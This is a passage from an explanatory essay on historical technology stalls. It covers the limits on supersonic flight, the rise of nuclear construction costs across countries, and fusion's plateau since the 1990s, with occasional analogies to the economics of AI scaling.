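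The FAA expects the first operators to meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, at about 340 metres per second near the ground and 295 at cruising altitude. A shock wave heading down into warmer air therefore bends away from the ground, as light bends when it passes from water into air. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the shock turns back up before it arrives and leaves only a faint rumble. In still air the highest speed that works is

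$$\frac{340}{295} \approx \text{Mach } 1.15$$

Winds and temperatures shift this limit, so crews would need accurate forecasts for the whole route. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 with its small test jet, the XB-1, which had first exceeded Mach 1 two weeks earlier.

Flying at Mach 1.15 cuts cruising time by only about a quarter compared with an ordinary jet, which cruises at about Mach 0.85. Between New York and Los Angeles, that saves a little over an hour. The proposal lifts the ban on speed but still prohibits nearly all sonic booms. Flying at Mach 1.7, the speed Boom plans for its airliner over the sea, would halve cruising time, but the boom would almost certainly exceed 0.11 psf.

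Making the boom quieter could remove that restriction. NASA's experimental X-59 has a very long nose and a shape that keeps its shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a soft thump. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reported that a week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude NASA designed it for. By late October, a year after its first flight, it had flown more than 40 times, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). Ryan's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) reported that NASA took ownership of the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, in November, and that the next stage is to measure its noise.

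After that, NASA (2026) plans to fly it over communities and ask residents how they react, as in the Oklahoma City tests but with less noise. Regulators would use the answers to set a permanent limit. For now, the FAA would not allow a thump above 0.11 psf, because it wants more research on whether the design suits commercial aircraft. ICAO does not expect to finish an international standard for such aircraft before 2031.

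Progress on an airliner that could use the new rules is slower. Boom's Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine manufacturers declined to join (InternetUA, *Повернення надзвукової авіації*, 2026), so Boom is developing an engine itself. On 21 November 2026 it ran the compressor, combustion chamber and high-pressure turbine, which form the engine's core, together for the first time. Boom will first use the core in a ground turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, and plans to start deliveries in mid-2027 (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). It still has to test a complete engine, build the aircraft and get both certified.

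United Airlines is one of Boom's customers, but its head, Scott Kirby, rejected Boom's 2029 target in October, saying "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). The FAA does not expect anyone to apply for aircraft certification based on its June proposal alone, because the take-off and landing rule has to come first.

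Overture's economics are better than Concorde's in some respects, because it would use more modern engines and lighter materials. Flying slower would also help a little. A rule of thumb from the aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann puts the best achievable lift-to-drag ratio at $4(M+3)/M$, where $M$ is the Mach number. That gives about 18 at Mach 0.85, 11 at Mach 1.7 and 10 at Mach 2. Slowing from Concorde's speed to Overture's therefore raises the ratio by only about a tenth, which leaves it far below that of ordinary jets. Boom therefore plans to sell only business-class seats. Business passengers on ordinary aircraft already pay for much more space and fuel than economy passengers do, so the extra cost of supersonic speed would be a smaller share of their fare.

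The market has also grown, with world air traffic in 2024 between five and six times what it was in 1987, when the two airlines had thirteen Concordes in service. If supersonic travel had kept the same small share of traffic, airlines would now need about 75 aircraft of 100 seats, or 90 to 125 of Overture's size. Boom's total of about 130 orders and preliminary orders is close to that range. But the airlines that flew Concorde never had to pay its development costs, and early orders can be cancelled. About one in eight of the more than 70 options on Concorde became a firm order, and at that rate Boom's 130 would yield about 16.

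So far, only the legal part of the stall is close to ending, and mostly for flights at around Mach 1.15. The deployment stall continues, with no supersonic airliners in service. If Kirby is right and Overture arrives in 2030 or later, at least fifty years will have passed since the last Concorde was delivered.

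## Nuclear fission power: why construction stalled in some countries and not in others

Nuclear power stations, unlike supersonic airliners, sold well. They use the heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam, which drives turbines. Utilities in rich countries ordered hundreds of them in the 1960s and early 1970s. Orders then largely stopped in the United States and later in most of Europe, while South Korea kept building and China sped up. Because these countries used similar reactors, comparing them is closer to an experiment than anything in the history of Concorde.

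### From order boom to standstill

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors up to 1978 and then none for three decades. They cancelled more than 100 of them, including every one ordered after 1973. Worldwide, most construction also came in one burst. Between 1975 and 1988 the world added 250 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity, according to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*. That equals two-thirds of the capacity operating today. One gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.

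Reactors last for decades and cost little to run, so output stayed high long after construction slowed. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity kept rising until 1996, when it reached 17.5%. By 2025 it had halved to 8.8%, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Green, a critic of the industry, takes his figures from the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report. The number of operating reactors peaked at 438 in 2002 and was 411 in July 2026.

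The share fell mainly because the world used more electricity. Reactors generated a record 2,703 terawatt-hours in 2025, 40 more than in 2006. By the 10% rule, world output has been stalled since 2006 at the latest, which is not yet long enough to count as a lasting stall. Outside China, however, output fell 14% between 2006 and 2025.

### What a negative learning rate does

Engineers expected reactors to get cheaper with practice. The standard measure of this is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, use the usual formula, in which cost is a power of cumulative production $x$:

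$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-b} \qquad\qquad \text{learning rate} = 100\,(1 - 2^{-b})$$

For 107 American plants, they estimated a learning rate of −115% using overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. At that rate, $2^{-b}$ is 2.15, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15.

The table shows how the cost of a plant that starts at $1,000 per kilowatt changes over three doublings. It also includes the 6% rate that an international guideline recommends planners assume for new reactor designs, and the rate of 10% or more that *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) quotes for wind farms.

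| Cumulative capacity | American reactors, −115% | Planning guideline, 6% | Wind farms, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,150 | $940 | $900 |
| 4 | $4,620 | $884 | $810 |
| 8 | $9,940 | $831 | $729 |

American nuclear plants cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s, and the most expensive later ones cost nearly $11,000, according to the essay *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

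An average like this could hide designs that did get cheaper, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs that Americans had built in quantity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. These increases don't prove that practice made builders worse, because wages, safety rules and reactor size changed over the same years in which capacity doubled, and the formula attributes their effects on cost to experience.

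### The argument over negative learning

France was the best place for practice to pay off. One state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors from a few standard designs, the first of them under licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. Three-quarters of the capacity came online in the 1980s, and the reactors ended up supplying close to 80% of the country's electricity. Yet Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called the result "negative learning by doing". His later case study, *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012), gives these averages:

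| Series | Reactors | Size, megawatts | Built | Months to build | Cost, thousand 1998 francs per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–79 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–85 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–87 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 1977–86 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–93 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–99 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler blames the rise in costs mainly on redesign. EDF wanted larger units, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state research agency wanted technological leadership, so builders could not apply some of what they had learned to each new series. He thinks safety improvements contributed little. But his figures suggest that redesign does not explain the whole rise, because costs had already risen by a third across the three 900-megawatt series, which differed little from one another.

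EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so Grubler inferred it from the company's yearly spending and its construction dates. In 2012 the French national auditor released the actual costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them and found that costs had risen by 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% by Grubler's estimates. His estimates were about right for the early reactors and too high for the late ones. By the auditor's figures, the most expensive pair of reactors cost about twice as much per megawatt as the cheapest.

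They also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor. This is the main evidence that standardisation lowers costs, but it is fairly weak. The auditor reported costs only for pairs of reactors, which leaves 29 data points, and in France size, experience and construction time all rose together. An ordinary regression could not separate their effects, so the finding depends on a statistical technique that first combines the correlated variables.

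*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It found that the American increase was an outlier, and that costs rose much more mildly in many other countries and fell in some places and periods. It concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Its main example was South Korea, where costs fell by half after the first reactor. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* added that there is hardly any other field in which people get worse at something the more they do it.

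Two groups of critics replied. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, pointed out that costs seemed to fall in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, South Korea. The Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them. They also objected that the early American declines came from small demonstration plants and from reactors sold under fixed-price contracts in the mid-1960s, which are weak evidence about the large plants that followed. Finally, they complained that the French audit left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding these costs raises the total by 14%, but would restore Grubler's steeper trend only if most of the missing money had gone into the later reactors.

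Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the 2016 paper gave inconsistent counts of Korean reactors, from 24 to 28, and suspected that some of its costs were estimates for unfinished plants. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget, and the average overrun was 117%. Both groups objected that the 2016 paper left out interest, which made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor.

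Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that the critics had confused whether reactors get more expensive over time with whether each one costs more than its own estimate. They also argued that interest rates differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in the cost of construction itself.

Lovering and colleagues are right that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. Costs rose about tenfold in the United States and two- or threefold in France for closely related reactors, so the technology alone cannot explain the increase. But a utility deciding whether to order a reactor also has to account for interest, and in nearly every country it would have seen construction become more expensive from the 1970s onwards.

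### Where the American money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues used government cost records for a single Westinghouse design to find out which parts of a plant drove the American increase. They divided its cost into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise. The rest came from the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

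The same records describe engineers changing designs during construction to meet new safety rules, and crews then tearing out and redoing finished work. Workers installed steel 40% more slowly in 1987 than in 1976, and concrete 50% more slowly. Interviews suggested that skilled workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or because another trade was in the way. These problems came partly from regulation and partly from bad management.

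It is hard to say how much of the cost increase came from regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building and attribute about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety procedures that interfered directly with work on site. People often quote this figure for whole plants, but the building's direct costs are only 3–4% of a plant's total. About four-fifths of the increase also came after 1987, long after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Much of it was due to a new design with a steel shell five times as thick.

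### Testing the causes across countries

People have blamed the stall on slower demand, interest rates, regulation, reactor design, cheap gas and accidents. A cause that explains the stall should be present where construction stopped and weak or absent where it continued. China is the most important comparison because it has built more nuclear power than any other country in the past twenty years. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiles China's construction costs from public sources.

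| | United States | France | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost per kilowatt | Up about tenfold | Up at least twofold | Halved, by the utility's figures | Halved by the early 2000s, stable since |
| Usual time to build | 9 years | 6 years | Shorter than the world median | 5–6 years |
| Who orders reactors | Dozens of utilities | One state utility | One state utility | A few state companies |
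| Electricity demand | Slowed after 1973 | Fell short of new supply in the 1980s | Grew fast during the main build-up | Still growing fast |

**Slower growth in demand** fits the timing of the stall best. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, which doubles it in ten years. After 1973 it grew by 2–3% a year, which adds only 22–34% in the same time. Utilities that had ordered reactors expecting demand to double no longer needed most of them. According to Koomey and colleagues, 40% of American cancellations came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In France, overcapacity led EDF to cut back abruptly after 1981, even though it had government support, cheap finance and stable rules. South Korea and China built reactors in electricity markets that kept growing.

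**Interest rates** made delays very expensive. If a builder spends the overnight cost in equal amounts at the end of each of $T$ years, and pays interest at a rate $r$, the total bill on completion is

$$\text{total} = \text{overnight cost} \times \frac{(1+r)^T - 1}{r\,T}$$

Interest adds 8% to the cost of a plant built over six years at a 3% rate, and 78% to the cost of one built over twelve years at 10%. Much of the American industry moved from roughly the first situation towards the second. Eash-Gates and colleagues put interest at about 35% of total cost for plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. That increase alone would nearly double the total cost of a plant with the same overnight cost. Chinese state companies, by contrast, borrow cheaply and sell their power under long-term contracts (Nye, *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*).

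**Regulation** explains much of the difference between the American and French cost increases, but not why French costs rose at all. French safety rules were stable and builders faced little interference, yet costs at least doubled. In the United States, rules changed while plants were half built, which made projects harder to run. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* calculates that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island cost 2.8 times as much as others and took 2.2 times as long. A capable builder could still cope with the new rules. St Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction during the accident, took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

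**Size and design** mattered in both countries. American utilities customised nearly every plant for its site, and EDF kept redesigning its reactors. South Korea and China started with imported reactors and made more of the parts at home with each project. Liu and colleagues consider this shift to domestic parts the main reason for China's savings, since some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones.

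But replacing imports saves money only once. Chinese costs stopped falling in the early 2000s and have shown no clear reduction since, while the country has gone from fewer than ten reactors to more than sixty. That is over two and a half doublings, so its recent learning rate is close to zero, which is far better than −115% but far below the rates for wind and solar power. The Chinese figures have not been independently audited, although they come from many public sources rather than one utility.

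**Cheap gas** arrived too late to explain the cancellations. In the 1970s the United States was short of gas, and from 1978 to 1987 federal law restricted its use in new power stations. Cheap gas did help to stop most of the reactors planned later. In the late 2000s American companies applied to build more than two dozen. Shale drilling then brought gas prices down, and the companies started building only four. They abandoned two in South Carolina after spending $9 billion. According to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*, the other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, took 11 years and cost $35 billion. The original estimate was $14 billion.

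**Accidents and public opposition** stalled nuclear power in some countries. Italy closed its last reactor in 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 18 Japanese reactors are still idle 15 years after Fukushima. In South Korea, politics interrupted a programme that was going well. A president elected in 2017 promised to reduce the country's dependence on nuclear power (*An Analysis of Moon Jae-in's Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, 2019), but his successor reversed the policy. China paused approvals after Fukushima, added safety features and carried on. Accidents did lasting damage to nuclear programmes mainly where governments had other sources of power and no strong reason to keep building.

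These causes overlapped, and there are too few countries to separate their effects cleanly. Most likely, weak demand and high interest rates stopped orders in the United States, while France stopped ordering because EDF had built as much as the country could use. High construction costs then probably made it hard to start again, because the experienced crews and suppliers had gone. Even France, with the best record in Europe, needed 17 years to build its next reactor, at Flamanville. A stall can therefore continue for different reasons than the ones that started it. If investors stopped paying for larger AI models during a recession, scaling would not necessarily resume when the recession ended.

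### The revival in late 2026

Governments and technology companies are now more enthusiastic about nuclear power than at any time since the 1970s. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) counts 38 countries that have endorsed a pledge to triple world capacity by 2050. Belgium has repealed its phase-out law, and Italy's lower house has voted to allow reactors again. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders intended to quadruple American capacity by 2050 and told the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

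Construction has hardly responded outside China and Russia. Builders began work on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Even the association, which represents the industry, estimates that tripling capacity would eventually require building about six times as fast. In September, IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026) reported that China had 37 reactors under construction, with a capacity of about 42 GW.

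By contrast, *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, June 2026) found that the pledge had produced only one final investment decision in the three countries that led it, the United States, Britain and France. The decision was for two reactors at Sizewell C in England, which will open in the late 2030s at best.

What is new this time is demand from data centres, many of them for AI. Couture and van de Wiel list the main agreements:

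| Company | Existing or restarted plants | New small reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Restart of Three Mile Island 1, 0.8 GW, late 2027 | – |
| Google | Restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa, 0.6 GW, 2029 | 0.5 GW by 2035 |
| Amazon | Existing Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, 1.9 GW | Target of 5 GW by 2039 |
| Meta | Existing plants, including Clinton in Illinois | In the 2030s; up to 6.6 GW by 2035 with the existing plants |

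Most of the power due before 2030 under these contracts comes from existing reactors. Buying the output of a working plant may keep it open or pay for an upgrade, but otherwise it just moves electricity from one customer to another. The two restarts would bring back 1.4 GW, about a thirtieth of what China has under construction. The Three Mile Island unit, next to the one that melted down in 1979, was closed by its owner in 2019 because it was losing money. Restarting a reactor avoids building a new plant, which is the expensive part of nuclear power.

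Small reactors are supposed to solve that problem. They give up some economies of scale, but factories can make most of each one, so their cost can fall with repetition. Whether this works depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose the first small reactor costs 50% more per kilowatt than a large one. At a learning rate of 10%, the top of the range in the forecasts that Eash-Gates and colleagues reviewed, the fifteenth unit would match the large reactor. At 5%, it would take about 240 units. There is little evidence yet about the actual rate, since no small reactor opened or began construction in 2025, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*.

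Technology companies could remove two of the obstacles that stopped American construction, because they need much more electricity and their long contracts make it easier for developers to borrow. They can do little about the cost of construction, which for Vogtle was about $16,000 per kilowatt including interest. They have not disclosed the prices they agreed to pay, so outsiders can't tell whether those prices would cover such a cost.

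A large reactor that an American company orders now would probably open in the mid-2030s or later. The buyer therefore has to forecast demand about ten years ahead, as utilities did in 1973. For a reactor meant to supply data centres, that forecast depends largely on AI continuing to grow, so a scaling stall could lead to another round of cancellations.

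## Fusion energy: rapid gains, then a long wait for larger machines

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that delivers electricity. From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, fusion experiments improved faster than computer chips. Then the best magnetic fusion machines stopped improving on the measures that matter most for producing power, and their records from the 1990s still stand. This was a capability stall, because there was no working product whose sales could fall.

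### What a fusion plasma has to achieve

The easiest fusion reaction to start combines two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to produce helium and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The tokamak, the most successful machine for holding the plasma, uses magnetic fields to keep it away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber.

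How well this works depends on the plasma's density $n$, its temperature $T$ and its energy confinement time $\tau_E$, which is how long it would take to lose its heat at the current rate of leakage. Multiplied together, they give the triple product. The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what values a useful reactor would need, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his reasoning to include leakage. In a steady plasma, the heat going in equals the heat going out:

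$$P_{\text{heating}} + \tfrac{1}{5}P_{\text{fusion}} = P_{\text{radiation}} + \frac{3nTV}{\tau_E}$$

The helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion power and leave it in the plasma, while the neutrons take the rest out through the walls. The last term is leakage from a plasma of volume $V$. The energy gain $Q$ is the fusion power divided by the heating power supplied from outside. Solving for the triple product gives

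$$nT\tau_E = \frac{3T^2}{\left(\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{Q}\right)\tfrac{1}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle E - C\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily nuclei fuse at temperature $T$, $E$ is the energy from one reaction and $C$ is a constant for radiation losses. If $Q$ is infinite, the plasma keeps itself hot with no outside heating. Physicists call this ignition, and the conditions for it are the Lawson criterion.

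Fusion researchers measure temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. The required triple product is lowest at around 14 keV, where an idealised plasma needs $4.6\times10^{20}$ keV·s/m³ for $Q=1$ and $2.9\times10^{21}$ for ignition. Raising the triple product sixfold therefore takes a plasma from producing as much fusion power as the heating it receives to needing no external heating. Under the scaling law for language models, a sixfold increase in compute brings a much smaller gain, lowering the loss by less than a tenth.

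$Q$ describes the plasma and not the power station. A plant loses more than half the heat when it makes electricity, and loses more when it turns some of that electricity back into plasma heating. For each unit of electricity a plant feeds back, it can export

$$Q_{\text{plant}} = \eta_{\text{electric}}\,\eta_{\text{heating}}\,(Q+1) - 1$$

units to the grid. Wurzel and Hsu take 0.4 as a typical efficiency for making electricity, and 0.7 for heating a magnetic plasma but only 0.1 for firing a laser. On those figures a magnetic plant breaks even at a $Q$ of about 2.6 and a laser plant at 24. They estimate that practical plants would need about 20 and 100 respectively.

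### The record before and after the mid-1990s

In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) updated their compilation of experimental results. The table shows some of the tokamaks from that compilation. TFTR was an American machine at Princeton, and JET was a European one in England.

| Tokamak | Year | Temperature, keV | Density, 10²⁰ per m³ | Confinement time, s | Triple product, keV·s/m³ |
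|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1997 | 28 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Alcator C-Mod, MIT | 2016 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.054 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| JET | 2023 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC, projected | 2027 | 20 | 4 | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| ITER, projected | 2039 | 20 | 1 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

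Between T-3 and TFTR the record rose almost 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a factor of about 8,000 over the same period. No tokamak in the compilation has beaten TFTR since. Its record is within a factor of four of the idealised ignition threshold, a gap that would have taken a little over three years to close at the old pace.

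TFTR's record triple product overstates its performance, because most of it came from a temperature far above the optimum. The fusion power in that shot was only 16% of the heating power. JET had a lower triple product in October 1997 but produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a $Q$ of 0.63. That is still the highest $Q$ of any magnetic machine, so 1997 is a better starting date for the stall than 1995.

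JET's last experiments show why one measure isn't enough. In October 2023, JET released 69 megajoules in a single shot, a record for total fusion energy, but with a $Q$ of only 0.37. The energy was about 19 kilowatt-hours, less than an American home uses in a day. JET's operators wanted longer pulses and a rehearsal for ITER, the next large tokamak. Wurzel and Hsu note that the operators were not trying to set a record for gain. JET closed in December 2023. Other tokamaks have since held plasmas for much longer, including France's WEST for 22 minutes in February 2025, though without the tritium needed to produce much fusion power.

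The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers instead. They heat the inside of a small metal container, and the resulting X-rays crush a fuel pellet to enormous density for about a ten-billionth of a second. The best $Q$ rose from 0.03 in 2019 to 0.69 in August 2021, 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. By then, eight shots had exceeded 1. As the Lawson criterion implies, gain rose steeply once the fuel began to heat itself. NIF made these gains with better pellets and only about 10% more laser energy, without building a larger machine.

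A power station based on NIF is still a long way off. Harvard's Belfer Center calculates that, even on optimistic assumptions, turning the fusion energy from NIF's best shot into electricity would supply only about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used.

### Physics, money and the size of the next machine

Plasma physics alone does not explain the stall in tokamaks, because after JET nobody built a larger one for tritium to test whether it would perform better. Physics did make progress harder than planners had expected. Stronger heating makes a plasma more turbulent, so it leaks heat faster, and TFTR, which was supposed to reach $Q=1$, got no further than 0.28. A larger machine can compensate, because heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma. In the formulas that designers fit to past experiments, confinement time rises with roughly the square of a machine's size if other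 conditions stay the same.

A famous 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration supports the view that lack of money delayed fusion. It projected that the highest of five spending levels would lead to a demonstration plant in 1990, a moderate level would lead to one in 2005, and the lowest would never lead to one. Congress spent about $320 million on magnetic fusion in 1977 and about $230 million in 1997, less than a third as much after inflation. In 1996 it cut the budget by about a third, and TFTR shut down the following spring.

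The plan is good evidence that the United States never paid for the programme its own experts thought necessary. It is weaker evidence that the money would have worked, because it predates the discovery of how badly strong heating affected confinement. More money would at least have paid for more attempts. American physicists designed a compact machine with powerful copper magnets to study a plasma that mostly heated itself, but the government cancelled it in 1991 because of its cost. The machine could not have run long enough to serve as a power plant, but it might have broken the records of the 1990s.

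Further gains came to depend almost entirely on ITER, which is under construction in southern France. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a $Q$ of 10, in a plasma with about ten times the volume of JET's. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international fusion project to President Reagan in 1985. Its members spent the 1990s designing a machine, decided it was too expensive and designed a smaller one that would cost about half as much. They then argued until 2005 about where to put it. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006.

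| Schedule dating from | Start of operation | Years away | Start of operation with tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 |

Over 18 years, the starting date moved back by 18 years. The latest schedule is slightly better than it looks, because the machine will start more complete than earlier plans intended. JET, by comparison, made its first plasma in 1983, five years after its members set up the project.

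The cost also rose, from an original construction estimate of about €5 billion, of which Europe was to pay a little under half. By October 2025 the European Union's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Inflation accounts for less than half of the difference.

Some of this came from the way the members share the work. Each makes parts at home, so that its own industry gains experience, and ships them to France, where they have to fit together. Replacing a partner is difficult, and Russia still has a role despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some vessel sections were out of shape and that cooling pipes were cracking, and they had to lift out a section they had already installed.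 This delayed the main route to a high-gain plasma, whereas it would have delayed only one team if the field had a dozen machines of this class.

The size of the next machine therefore seems to be the main cause of the stall. Tight budgets made it worse, because no single country would pay for such a machine and the partnership that replaced national projects was slow.

### What stronger magnets changed

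The pressure a tokamak can hold rises with roughly the square of its magnetic field, and the fusion power per cubic metre rises with roughly the fourth power of the field. Doubling the field can therefore produce about 16 times the fusion power from the same volume. Copper coils can produce strong fields but overheat within seconds. Superconducting coils can run continuously, but the kind ITER uses stops superconducting if the field gets too strong, which limits ITER to about 5.3 tesla at the centre of its plasma.

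Alcator C-Mod, an MIT tokamak with copper magnets, showed what a small machine could achieve with strong magnetic fields. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) tells its history for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the company that grew out of it. On 30 September 2016, its last day of operation, C-Mod reached almost a tenth of TFTR's triple product in about one cubic metre of plasma, compared with more than thirty cubic metres in TFTR.

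A newer kind of superconductor, made as a thin tape, works in much stronger magnetic fields. CFS and MIT tested a large coil of it at 20 tesla in 2021. CFS's SPARC tokamak, in Massachusetts, should have a field of 12 tesla at the centre of its plasma and about a fortieth of ITER's plasma volume. Its projected triple product in the table is nearly the same as ITER's, because a plasma four times as dense makes up for a much shorter confinement time. Private investors can afford a machine of that size, so stronger magnets address what was probably the main cause of the stall.

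There is still a lower limit on size, so a power-producing tokamak can't be tested on a workbench. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) explains that a high-gain plasma needs a minimum amount of fusion power because that power is its main source of heat. Most of the designs in the report would produce 100 to 500 megawatts of heat, enough for about 40 to 200 megawatts of electricity before subtracting what the plant itself uses.

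### Where the projects stand in late 2026

ITER's assembly is going better than its history would suggest. Workers installed the sixth of the vessel's nine modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and placed the seventh on 25–26 November. The last two should be installed by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The vessel is only one part of the machine, and tritium operation is still planned for 2039.

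SPARC could overtake it by more than a decade. CFS raised another $1 billion in July, after $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). CFS predicts in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) that SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to exceed $Q=1$. CFS has an interest in saying so, but SPARC's designers relied on much the same confinement data as ITER's, and those data predict a $Q$ well above 1.

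Other private machines have further to go. The best published triple product from Zap Energy, which squeezes a column of plasma with an electric current, is about what tokamaks achieved in 1974. TAE Technologies, which uses a different magnetic arrangement, has reached about the level of tokamaks in 1972. These designs could be cheaper than tokamaks, but they have yet to match most of the gains tokamaks made before 1995.

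Fusion funding is no longer as scarce. Start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), a press article reposted by nuclear-news. That is about twice the 1977 American fusion budget in today's money. If progress stays slow despite this funding, it will be harder to blame the stall on a lack of money.

Governments are also preparing for fusion power plants. *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that Britain has invited bids worth £138 million for work on its STEP prototype, including the "breeder blanket", a layer around the plasma in which neutrons turn lithium into new tritium fuel. France announced a ten-year strategy in November, according to *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The European Commission followed on 2 December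 with a plan to have rules and finance ready by 2034, though Feore points out that 2034 is not a date for generating electricity.

### How fast costs could fall after a first plant

A high $Q$ would not make fusion cheap. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collected cost projections from 56 studies published since 1975. For magnetic fusion, the projected construction cost averages about $12,600 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,100 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars and excluding interest. Those figures imply a learning rate of about 20%, while the implied rate for laser fusion is 30%.

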